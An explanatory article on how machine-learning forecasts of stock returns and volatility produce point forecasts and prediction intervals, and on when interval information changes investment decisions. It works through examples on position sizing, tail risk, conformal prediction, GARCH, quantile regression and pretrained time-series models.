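# Interval and point forecasts in machine-learning models of financial time series, and what intervals add to decisions

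## What does an interval forecast say that a point forecast does not?

A point forecast is a single number for a future quantity, such as a return of 1% on a stock next month. An interval forecast, which statisticians more often call a prediction interval, is a range with a probability attached, such as a 90% chance that the return will fall between −12.2% and 14.2%. The same machine-learning model can produce both. Such a model is a program that learns its forecasting rule from past data instead of following one that a person wrote. Investors and banks use these models to forecast returns and the size of market swings.

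### Prices, returns and noise

A financial time series is a record of one financial quantity at successive dates, such as a share's closing price each day or an exchange rate each minute. Forecasters usually model the return, which is the percentage change in price over a period, and seldom the price itself. Tomorrow's price is nearly always close to today's, so a model that repeats today's price has a tiny error but gives no reason to buy or sell. Returns can also be compared between a $5 share and a $500 one, and they do not drift upward over the decades as prices do. The other usual target is volatility, the standard deviation of returns over a period (roughly, their typical distance from the average). Volatility is much easier to forecast than the return because calm days tend to come in runs, as do turbulent ones.

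Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses engineering terms to describe each observation in such a series as a signal, the predictable part, plus noise. The signal in stock returns is faint, in large part because investors compete. If public information showed that a stock would rise next week, people would buy it now, and the price would rise now. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) adds that prediction is difficult because the number of candidate predictors grows quickly relative to the amount of data.

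To measure how faint the signal is, researchers need an out-of-sample test, in which they judge a model only on data later than any they used to build it. Otherwise, a flexible model can look good by fitting chance patterns in past data. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, cites two studies as warnings. Welch and Goyal showed in 2008 that predictors of the stock market's return could fit their original sample and then fail outside it. McLean and Pontiff found in 2016 that the returns to known trading signals were lower after the original sample ended, and especially after academics published the signals.

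Barendse and Cheng (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, ran a large recent test of this kind. They trained nine kinds of model, from a simple regression to deep neural networks, on 94 characteristics of each US firm and on macroeconomic data. They fitted the models on data from 1957–1974, used 1975–1986 to choose the settings, and forecast 1987. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process until they had forecasts for about 2.86 million monthly stock returns up to the end of 2021. They scored each model by its out-of-sample R², the percentage by which it cuts the average squared error of a naive forecast, here a return of zero. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) uses the historical average instead, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The nine models scored between 0.07% and 0.33%. For a stock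 whose monthly returns typically differ from zero by 8 percentage points, the best of those scores would reduce the typical error only to about 7.99 points.

Large pretrained forecasting models face the same problem. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026), even the models with the lowest errors did not closely track actual returns over a sample window of 20 business days, and many of the differences between the top models were small enough to be due to chance.

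### One distribution, several summaries

Because returns are noisy, a best guess is only a small part of what a model can provide. A model can also assign a probability to every possible return, and together these probabilities form the predictive distribution. Suppose the predictive distribution for a stock's monthly return is normal (a symmetric bell curve), with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 8%. Those two numbers determine the whole distribution, including a chance of about 45% of a loss and about 2% of a loss greater than 15%.

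A point forecast summarizes this distribution in one number, usually the mean but sometimes the median (the value with half the probability on either side). The two are equal in a bell curve, here at 1%, but can be far apart in a lopsided distribution. For example, a stock with a 10% chance of gaining 30% and a 90% chance of losing 2% has a mean return of 1.2% and a median return of −2%, so two correct point forecasts for it can have opposite signs.

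Forecasters can also report any other quantile, the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. For the stock with the 8% standard deviation, the 5% quantile is −12.2% and the 95% quantile is 14.2%, and these are the ends of the 90% prediction interval. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) gives the general rule: for a probability of 1 − α, the interval runs from the α/2 quantile of the predictive distribution to the 1 − α/2 quantile. Under a normal distribution that comes to the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For 90% the multiple is 1.645, so the calculation is

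1% ± 1.645 × 8% = −12.2% to 14.2%.

The bell curve is a convenient assumption, but extreme months occur in real markets more often than it implies. Chatfield advises checking the assumption and, where the tails are heavy, taking the multiple from another distribution or from the model's own past errors.

A reader cannot work out the interval from the 1% point forecast alone. Another asset might have the same point forecast but a standard deviation of 2%, which would give it a 90% prediction interval from −2.3% to 4.3% and a 31% chance of a loss.

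### Two ranges around the same 1%

There is another range that people put around a forecast, and it is much narrower. The 1% is itself an estimate. The model learned it from one stretch of history, and a different stretch would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary in this way. Suppose it is 0.5%. Then

1% ± 1.645 × 0.5% = 0.2% to 1.8%,

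and this is the 90% confidence interval for the expected return. It is one sixteenth as wide as the prediction interval.

Both ranges are correct because they are for different quantities. The prediction interval is for next month's return, which everyone will know in a month. The confidence interval is for the average return over a great many months exactly like this one, which nobody will ever observe. Chatfield explains that a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, whereas a future value is still random at the time of the forecast. The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* notes that people often confuse the two intervals.

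An investor who wants to know how bad next month could be needs the lower end of the forecast interval, −12.2%. The confidence interval is for the average return. Because it stays above zero, it offers some reassurance that the stock earns something on average, even with a 45% chance of a loss next month. Reading it as a forecast of next month's return is a mistake, because on these numbers the return would land between 0.2% and 1.8% in about 8% of months, not 90%.

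In course notes from McGill University, the two interval formulas for a simple regression have the same centre and differ only in that the prediction interval adds the variance of the noise to the variance of the estimate. If the 8% in the example is noise alone, the combined variance is 8² + 0.5² = 64.25, and the standard deviation rises from 8% to 8.02%. Allowing for the error in the estimate therefore moves each end of the prediction interval by less than 0.03 of a percentage point.

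More data would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval. If the 1% were a plain average of past monthly returns, a standard error of 0.5% would require 256 months of history, a little over 21 years. With 85 years of history, the confidence interval would be half as wide if the stock's true average had stayed constant all that time, which is a generous assumption. The prediction interval would still run from about −12% to 14%.

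### Outcome noise and model uncertainty

The two intervals differ in width because they reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Outcome noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness in the return that no model can remove. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the model's own estimate, which more or better data could reduce. The confidence interval for the expected return reflects only model uncertainty. The prediction interval should reflect both, but in the example outcome noise accounts for more than 99% of the variance.

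*Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) splits a forecast's variance into model uncertainty and outcome noise in a way that also applies to returns. Each version of the model that is plausible given the data has its own predicted mean and variance. The variance of those means is the model uncertainty, the average of those variances is the outcome noise, and the two add up to the total variance of the forecast. A model can therefore get the market's randomness about right and still predict the average return poorly. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) makes this point about its own trading system, which therefore estimates the two parts separately.

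The line between outcome noise and model uncertainty depends on what the forecaster knows. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models*, define outcome noise as the variability that remains given a stated set of information and assumptions. For example, a drug company's share price may jump on the day a regulator rules on its product. For a model that has only past prices, that jump is part of the outcome noise. If the inputs also include the date of the ruling, the model can at least give that day a wider interval than a quiet day.

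Researchers still disagree about how much of the apparent noise is really noise. According to *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), when there are very many predictors, limited samples prevent even the best current methods from recovering the true signal, so out-of-sample scores systematically understate how predictable returns are. If that is right, part of the apparent outcome noise in the tests is model uncertainty, and a figure like 0.33% is a lower bound on predictability. The additional predictability does not help an investor today, who has to work with the signal that models can find.

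Model uncertainty also shrinks more slowly than the size of the datasets suggests, because stocks rise and fall together. A dataset of 2.86 million monthly returns contains far fewer than 2.86 million independent observations. Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* that, under certain technical conditions, the error in a neural network's estimate of expected returns comes mainly from shocks that hit all stocks at once. This error falls with the square root of the number of months, and adding more stocks to the same months reduces it little.

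Standard errors also omit some sources of forecast error. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) lists five sources: random noise in each observation, error in the model's estimated parameters, and uncertainty about the model's settings, whether it was the right model for the past, and whether it will stay right. A confidence interval usually covers only the error in the parameters. A prediction interval should cover all five, but the standard ways of computing one often don't. Chatfield reports that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow because models usually do worse on new data than on the data used to build them. The 0.5% in the example is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty about the 1%.

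### Points used as if they were true

Most machine-learning research on returns nevertheless produces only point forecasts. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) observes that studies in which neural networks beat older models at forecasting stock returns generally don't treat uncertainty in a principled way. A common procedure is to forecast next month's return for every stock, rank the stocks by forecast, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth (sell borrowed shares, a trade that gains if their price falls).

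Researchers judge the resulting portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. In Barendse and Cheng's test, three broad US market portfolios had annual Sharpe ratios between 0.52 and 0.61. The buy-and-short portfolio from their best model, which had an R² of 0.33%, reached 2.20. A weak signal can evidently be valuable when an investor spreads it over thousands of stocks and much of the noise averages out. The result is fragile, though. Two deeper networks with R² values of 0.07% and 0.08% had Sharpe ratios close to zero, and none of the nine models did significantly better than the market when the researchers used the forecasts to time the S&P 500 index.

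The Sharpe ratio does not depend on the order in which losses arrive, so investors also look at drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its earlier peak. Liao and colleagues used a neural network's point forecasts to build a portfolio of up to 500 of the largest US firms and tested it on data from 1983–2021. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.15, against 0.69 for holding the same firms in equal amounts. Its largest drawdown was 68%, against 54% for the equal holdings.

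The formula for that portfolio's holdings used the forecasts with no allowance for error. Liao and colleagues say the field generally does this, using predictions "as if they were true values". Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Adjusted Sorting for Asset Pricing with Machine Learning*, likewise find that portfolio construction largely ignores how uncertain each stock's estimate is. With the example's numbers, a rule that sets the size of a holding in proportion to its expected return makes the holding five times too large if the true average is 0.2% rather than the forecast 1%. A ranking puts a stock with a forecast of 1% above one with a forecast of 0.9%, even when the standard error of each is 0.5%.

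## When does a decision need more than a point forecast?

Treating a point forecast as if it were true can be harmless or damaging, depending on what the decision-maker loses when the outcome differs from the forecast. Statisticians describe this with a loss function, which assigns a loss to every combination of choice and outcome. The loss function determines which features of the predictive distribution matter to the choice.

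### The best single number

Suppose the cost of a miss grows with its square, so that a miss of 4 points costs four times as much as a miss of 2. Let Y be the outcome, μ its mean under the predictive distribution, and x the number the decision-maker picks. The expected loss has two parts:

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − x)².

The variance does not depend on x, and the second part is zero only when x = μ, so the decision-maker needs only the mean. A wider distribution raises the expected loss but does not change the choice.

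Many real costs are lopsided. *Choice under uncertainty* has the example of a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents to make and sell for $1.50. Each bagel too few loses $1.40 of profit, and each bagel too many loses 10 cents. Let F(x) be the probability that demand is no higher than x. If the baker makes one bagel more than x, it goes to waste with probability F(x) and sells with probability 1 − F(x). Baking more pays until the expected waste equals the expected profit:

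cost of one too many × F(x) = cost of one too few × (1 − F(x)).

Solving for F(x) gives

F(x) = cost of one too few / (cost of one too few + cost of one too many).

The best number to make is the demand quantile at that level, which here is 1.40/1.50, or about 93%. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618 bagels. Making 500 would cost an average of about $48 a day in waste and lost profit, compared with about $16 for 618.

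The problem appears to date from 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should keep to cover random withdrawals. If being a dollar short costs the bank nine times as much as holding an idle dollar, its best reserve is the 90% quantile of withdrawals. If the two costs are equal, the best reserve is the median. The loss function can even change the sign of the best forecast. For the lopsided stock with a mean return of 1.2% and a median of −2%, the best forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

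One number is still enough in all these cases, if it is the right one. Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a position should exceed only with a stated small probability, is also a single quantile. A bank that needs only its 1% VaR does not need the upper end of an interval.

### Naming the summary

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows what happens when nobody specifies which number a forecaster should report. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset with a long-run average of 1. A "statistician" who knows the process behind the data forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. A fourth forecaster also knows the process but adapts the forecast to each error measure.

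| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Adapts to the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error (the miss divided by the forecast). The statistician's knowledge is perfect, but she reports the mean while absolute error rewards the median, which in this lopsided distribution is less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either disclose the error measure in advance or name the summary they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. In the second case, they should also use an error measure that this summary minimizes on average. For the quantile at level α, the usual choice is

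S(x, y) = (1 − α)(x − y) if the forecast x is at or above the outcome y, and α(y − x) if it is below.

With α at 93%, this is the same as the baker's problem except for the units. No such measure exists for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst x% of cases, if a forecaster reports it alone.

An interval forecast needs to specify more than its probability. A 90% interval could run from the 5% to the 95% quantile, from the 2% to the 92% quantile, or over the shortest range that has a 90% probability of containing the outcome. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) call comparing intervals difficult, "and perhaps unsolvable", when forecasters state the 90% but not the quantiles. According to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020), a suitable error measure exists for the interval with equal tails (5% to 95%) but not for the shortest one.

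### How much to hold

An investor deciding how much of a stock to buy has to choose a weight, the share of wealth to put in it. Let w be that weight, with the rest in a risk-free asset, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the stock's excess return, its return above the risk-free rate. A mean-variance investor likes a high average return and dislikes variance, and maximizes

U(w) = wμ − (γ/2)w²σ².

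The number γ is the investor's risk aversion. Doubling the weight doubles the expected gain but quadruples the penalty, so at some point buying more stops being worthwhile. Setting the derivative, μ − γwσ², to zero gives the best weight:

w = μ / (γσ²).

The point forecast is only the numerator of the formula, which is often called the Merton share after a 1969 paper by the economist Robert Merton. *Merton Share Derivations* (2024), from the investment firm Elm Wealth, explains why the denominator contains the variance rather than the standard deviation. If returns are independent from month to month, the expected return and the variance both grow in proportion to time, so the weight is the same whether the investor measures them by the month or by the year. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of time.

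Take two stocks with the same forecast excess return of 1% a month and an investor with a risk aversion of 5. Stock A has a standard deviation of 4% and stock B has one of 8%. The weights, if the investor holds one stock or the other, are

A: 0.01 / (5 × 0.04²) = 1.25, and

B: 0.01 / (5 × 0.08²) = 0.3125.

The investor should borrow a quarter of their wealth to buy more of A, but put less than a third of their wealth in B. Someone who sees only the two point forecasts has no reason to treat the stocks differently. If that person gives B the weight that suits A, the utility is

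1.25 × 1% − 2.5 × 1.25² × 0.08² = 1.25% − 2.5% = −1.25% a month.

With the right weight, the utility is about +0.16%. These figures are equivalent to sure returns, so the investor would be as well off paying 1.25% of their wealth every month as holding the position with the wrong weight. Holding no stock has a utility of zero, which is clearly better than holding that position.

Giving A the weight that suits B lowers utility from 0.63% to 0.27%, a loss of about 0.35 percentage points, compared with 1.41 for giving B the weight that suits A. Utility falls with the square of the distance from the best weight, and holding more than twice the best weight is worse than holding none of the asset. An investor who has the right mean but underestimates the standard deviation will hold more than twice the best weight if the true standard deviation is more than 1.41 times the estimate.

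An investor who knows the shape of the distribution can calculate the missing standard deviation from a prediction interval. For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is the width of the 90% interval divided by 3.29. Stock B's interval of −12.2% to 14.2% is 26.4 percentage points wide, which gives a standard deviation of about 8%. Whether such forecasts are accurate enough to improve position sizes in real markets has to be tested empirically.

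The interval does not protect against an error in the mean. If B's true average excess return is only 0.2%, the weight of 0.3125 gives a utility of about −0.09% a month, even though the 8% was correct. Some investors allow for this model uncertainty by using a confidence interval for the expected return to reduce μ.

The mean-variance objective is an approximation. In *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, Whelan (2026) derives a similar objective for any investor with a smooth utility function who values each extra dollar less than the last, without assuming that returns are normal. His formula gives slightly smaller weights, about 1.18 instead of 1.25 for stock A. He also tested the effect of allowing for lopsided returns, using US data from 1926 to 2026 on a stock-and-bond portfolio and on ten industry portfolios. This raised the total amount invested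 by between 3% and 14% and shifted the share of any one asset by at most about 4 percentage points. For broad portfolios like these, the mean, variances and covariances contain most of what an investor needs. He did not test individual stocks or options, whose returns can be much more lopsided.

### When an interval changes nothing

A risk-neutral investor, who cares only about average profit, can often ignore the interval. For example, if trading costs are 0.2%, a forecast excess return of 1% justifies investing a fixed sum whether the standard deviation is 4% or 8%.

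A forecast of the mean return is enough for a risk-neutral investor only when profit is proportional to the return. This isn't true of a call option, the right to buy a stock at a set price, because its buyer gains when the stock rises but loses no more than the option's cost when it falls. If the set price equals today's price and the mean return is 1%, the average payoff before subtracting that cost is about 2.1% of the stock price when the standard deviation of returns is 4%, and about 3.7% when it is 8%, so even a risk-neutral buyer needs to know the spread.

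An investor also doesn't need a new interval each month if the spread never changes. With a constant standard deviation of 8% and a risk aversion of 5, the weight is always 31.25 times the forecast. Once the investor knows the 8%, only the point forecast affects the decision. Most markets have both calm and turbulent months, so a constant spread describes them poorly.

Uncertainty can also affect how an investor ranks stocks. The investor might divide each stock's forecast return by its standard deviation, or subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each forecast. If every stock is equally uncertain, both methods keep the order of the point forecasts. But dividing ranks a stock with a forecast of 1% and a standard deviation of 8% below one with a forecast of 0.9% and a standard deviation of 4%.

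### When an interval is too little

A separate interval for each stock does not show whether the stocks tend to fall together. Pennacchi, in *Mean-Variance Analysis*, notes that because assets can move together, an asset's appeal in a portfolio may differ from its appeal on its own. In an exercise from Rigamonti's *Portfolio Theory*, an investor with a risk aversion of 4 chooses weights for two assets. Their expected excess returns are 0.6% and 0.4%, their standard deviations are about 5.5% and 3.9%, and their correlation is about 0.94. If the investor considered each asset separately, the weights would be 0.50 and 0.67. The best portfolio has weights of 0.50 and zero, because the second asset adds almost the same risk as the first for less return. Combining the two separate weights would lose about nine tenths of the best portfolio's utility.

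An interval also leaves out the shape of the tails. Suppose stock B's normal distribution is replaced by a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. If the mean is still 1% and the 90% interval is still −12.2% to 14.2%, the 5% VaR is the same too. But the average loss in the worst 5% of months is 15.5% under the normal distribution and 20.7% under the t distribution. A loss of more than 30% should occur about once in 19,000 months under the normal distribution and about once in 170 under the t distribution. An investor who borrows to buy stocks may go bankrupt in such a month, and the 90% interval doesn't show how likely that is.

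### Guarding against bad outcomes

Some decision-makers care less about the average result than about the best result they can count on with, say, 90% probability. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets suit these decision-makers. A prediction set is a collection of outcomes with a stated probability of containing the true one, and a prediction interval is the most familiar kind. Conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to determine the width of intervals, is one way to make such sets.

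In Kiyani and colleagues' theory, the decision-maker values each action by a low quantile of its utility, which is the highest level that utility will reach with probability 1 − α, where α is the accepted chance of falling short. They call this quantile the value at risk, although here it is a lower bound on utility and not a loss. Given a prediction set with coverage 1 − α, the decision-maker follows the max-min rule and picks the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set.

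Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof that, when coverage holds in each situation, a decision-maker who has only a suitably chosen prediction set can achieve as high a utility floor as one who has the whole distribution. The outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and utility is then at least as high as in the worst case within the set, so that worst case is a valid floor. For the action with the highest possible floor, the outcomes at which its utility reaches that floor have a combined probability of at least 1 − α. These outcomes therefore form a valid prediction set, and the max-min rule applied to it achieves the same floor.

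The best set depends on the decision and is often not the standard interval. For someone fully invested in stock B who wants a floor that the return will exceed with 90% probability, the best 90% set has only a lower end, the 10% quantile, which is −9.3%. The lower end of the standard 90% interval, −12.2%, is lower than necessary because the return will exceed it with 95% probability.

Maximizing the floor is an extreme way to decide how much to hold. Any purchase or short sale of stock B has more than a 10% chance of losing money, so an investor who wants the highest floor at 90% would hold none of it. A floor is more useful as a limit. An investor who will accept a loss of more than 5% in at most one month in twenty can put up to 5/12.2, or 41%, of their wealth in B. The investor can then choose the holding with the highest average utility within that limit.

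The theorem also requires that the accepted chance of falling short be below one half and that the decision-maker know their own utility function. The outcome must not depend on the action, which rules out trades large enough to move the price. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to outcomes that depend on the action by using a separate prediction set for each action.

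The main results of Kiyani and colleagues also use coverage that holds on average over all situations. If four months in five are calm, a 90% set could contain the outcome in 95% of calm months but only 70% of turbulent ones. An investor would then have the least protection in turbulent months, when it matters most. For sets built from a limited sample, the proof assumes that past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Financial returns generally violate this condition because turbulent days tend to cluster.

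### What an expected-utility maximizer wants

A decision-maker who maximizes expected utility would rather have the whole predictive distribution, because expected utility weights each outcome by its probability. Kiyani and colleagues call such people "risk neutral", which can confuse readers from finance, because an investor who values each extra dollar less than the last is risk-averse about money but still maximizes expected utility.

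For this investor, the useful property is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictive distribution is fully calibrated, an investor who relies only on the forecasts maximizes expected utility by acting as if they were correct. Simeone points out that a forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes is also calibrated. A calibrated forecast may therefore contain little information.

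Kiyani and colleagues compared their max-min method with maximizing expected utility on medical images and film ratings, not market data. In the medical test, a model classified chest X-rays and a decision rule then chose a treatment, further testing or no action. Maximizing expected utility gave the highest average utility but chose no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The max-min method, with an accepted miss rate of 2%, reduced this share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In the film test, it recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked and lowered average utility by 15%. The loss in average utility from setting a floor therefore depends heavily on the problem, and these figures do not apply to investing.

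Sometimes a prediction set is all that an expected-utility maximizer has. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show that the max-min rule is then incomplete because it ignores everything outside the set. For each action, they calculate the highest expected loss that is consistent with the set's coverage:

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

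where the second term applies only if the loss outside is larger. The best action is the one that makes this total smallest.

An investor could sell crash insurance on stock B, receiving 0.2% of the stock's price and covering any fall beyond 15% over the next month. The seller keeps the full 0.2% at every outcome inside the 90% interval, so an investor following the max-min rule would sell. If the stock became worthless, the seller would lose 84.8% of its original price. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives a worst-case expected loss of −0.2% + 0.1 × 85% = 8.3%, so an investor following their rule would not sell.

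With the whole distribution, the seller could calculate the average payout instead of assuming the worst case. That average is about 0.07% under the normal distribution, so the sale is profitable on average. Under the heavy-tailed distribution with the same 90% interval, it is about 0.3%, so the seller loses money on average.

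## How do machine-learning models produce intervals?

A model trained only to predict the average return provides no quantile, standard deviation or distribution. To get an interval, a forecaster can assume a formula for the variance, train the model to output more than a mean, compare several models, or measure the errors of past forecasts. Many working systems combine two of these methods.

### GARCH, the statistical baseline

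The usual benchmark is a statistical model called GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity). Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, trace it to the economist Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982, which Tim Bollerslev generalized in 1986. It computes today's variance from yesterday's variance and yesterday's shock, the part of the return that the model did not expect:

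variance today = ω + a × (shock yesterday)² + b × variance yesterday.

The forecaster estimates ω, a and b from past returns. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, use ω = 0.1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.85 in a simulation. If returns are in percent, these values imply a long-run variance of 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, or a daily standard deviation of 1.41%. Suppose that yesterday's variance was 2 and the price fell by 5% when the expected return was about zero. Today's variance is then

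0.1 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.3,

and the standard deviation is 2.07%. Under a normal distribution, the 90% interval widens overnight from ±2.3% to ±3.4%. The extra variance then shrinks by an average of 5% a day, so half of it is gone after about 14 trading days.

The choice of distribution matters mostly in the tails. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation would give a slightly narrower 90% interval, at ±3.2%, but a 1% quantile of −5.4% instead of −4.8%.

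GARCH captures outcome noise that changes over time. Its intervals leave out model uncertainty because they are calculated as if the estimated parameters were exact. The basic version also responds equally to a fall and a rise of the same size, a restriction that variants such as GJR-GARCH and EGARCH remove.

### Training a model to output quantiles

Most machine-learning models learn by minimizing a loss, so a forecaster can make one predict a quantile by changing the loss. The right choice is the error measure from the baker's problem, which machine-learning researchers call the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α, and an outcome y, it is

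L(q, y) = max{α(y − q), (1 − α)(q − y)}.

For the 5% quantile, an outcome one point below the forecast costs 0.95 and an outcome one point above it costs 0.05.

As with the bagels, raising the forecast q reduces the expected loss until a further increase would add as much as it removes, (1 − α)F(q) = α(1 − F(q)), which happens at F(q) = α. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, also prove that if the probability density is at least p throughout the range, a forecast that is off by d adds at least pd²/2 to the expected loss.

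To produce a 90% interval with quantile regression, the forecaster trains the model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles. Both ends of the interval can then depend on any input, such as recent volatility or an earnings date, without assuming a bell curve. The method has three weaknesses. The model learns only the quantiles it was trained on. The forecast quantiles can cross, with the 5% quantile above the 10% one. Data are also scarce in the tails, since 1,000 trading days contain only about ten outcomes below the 1% quantile. Like GARCH, quantile regression accounts for noise in the outcomes but not for uncertainty about the fitted model.

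### Networks that output a distribution

A neural network can also output the parameters of a distribution, for example a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each date. Training looks for the network weights that make the observed returns as probable as possible. For a normal distribution, this means minimizing the average of

ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A larger σ reduces the squared-miss term of the loss but increases the logarithm term. If the forecasts typically miss by 8 percentage points, the average loss is 2.58 when the network outputs σ = 8, 3.39 when it outputs σ = 4, and 2.90 when it outputs σ = 16. Setting σ to half the true spread therefore raises the loss more than setting it to double.

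The distribution does not have to be normal. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the Lag-Llama model uses a Student's t distribution and Toto 1.0 uses a mixture of several Student's t distributions. Other networks divide the range of outcomes into bins and predict a probability for each bin, which allows lopsided or two-peaked distributions.

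A formula for the distribution gives every quantile, including the 0.1% quantile, but a quantile that far into the tail depends mostly on the formula and hardly at all on data. A flexible network can also overfit its training returns. Its errors in training are then smaller than its errors on new data, so it learns a σ that is too small and produces intervals that are too narrow.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

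To measure model uncertainty, a forecaster can train the same network several times, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data, and see how much the forecasts differ. Suppose five networks forecast monthly returns of 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.6%, each with a standard deviation of 8%. The variance of the five means is 0.16 and the average predicted variance is 64, so the standard deviation of the combined forecast is √64.16, or 8.01%. The differences between the networks barely widen the prediction interval, so they are more useful as a measure of uncertainty about the average forecast of 1%.

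The method of combining models matters more when the models disagree more. Ebrahim and colleagues note that averaging the models' quantiles level by level gives a narrower distribution than mixing their probabilities. For example, if two models forecast −4% and 4%, each with a standard deviation of 8%, averaging the quantiles gives a standard deviation of 8%, while mixing the distributions gives √(64 + 16), or about 8.9%. Averaging the quantiles leaves out the disagreement between the models, which the ensemble was supposed to measure.

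In Bayesian methods, the forecaster starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and updates it with the data. The forecast averages over all plausible weights instead of using one best set. The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, they switch off a random part of the network, make a forecast, repeat this many times and use the spread of the results to form an interval. That spread depends partly on the share of the network they choose to switch off, so it needs checking against actual errors.

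Ensemble members trained on the same history are also affected by the same chance events in it. If technology stocks happened to do well in the sample, all five networks may forecast high returns for them, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. This matters for returns because, as Liao and colleagues proved, a network's error comes mainly from shocks that hit all stocks at once. Formal standard errors for a network's expected-return forecast are meant to account for those common shocks.

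### Pretrained time-series models

A pretrained time-series model, also called a time-series foundation model, is a large network trained on many series from fields such as energy, retail and weather. It can forecast a new series from the series' recent history without further training. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's current version, released in August 2026. It has 330 million parameters, was trained on more than a trillion time points, and outputs nine quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% level. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's model, which has 120 million parameters and also outputs the 1% and 99% quantiles.

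The choice of quantile levels limits how the forecasts can be used. TimesFM-3's widest interval is 80%, so a bank that needs a 1% quantile would have to extrapolate.

Other pretrained models generate sample paths, which are possible futures, and the forecaster estimates quantiles from them. Kronos, one such model, was trained on more than 12 billion price and volume records from 45 exchanges, according to *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026). Forecasters can use paths to estimate probabilities that they can't get from separate daily quantiles, such as the chance that a position loses 10% at any point in the next month. But tail forecasts need many paths. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) draws 20 paths per Kronos forecast and uses their median. The lowest of 20 paths is only at about the 5% quantile.

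Recent tests on financial data have had mixed results. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on 50 stocks, currencies and futures. The main benchmark was Log-HAR, a simple regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest pretrained model, had a lower average loss than Log-HAR at all three horizons of one, five and 22 days. At one day, its loss was 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's, while the worst pretrained model's was 53.5% higher. Several of the models forecast lower variances than Log-HAR, so intervals built from their forecasts would also be narrower.

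Returns are harder to forecast. Brini reports that general-purpose pretrained models consistently did worse than ensembles of decision trees in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), which covers daily returns from 94 countries. Models pretrained on financial data did substantially better than the general-purpose ones. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, pretrained models performed best in eight of ten comparisons on five large US stocks, but only two of the forecasts were significantly better than always predicting a return of zero.

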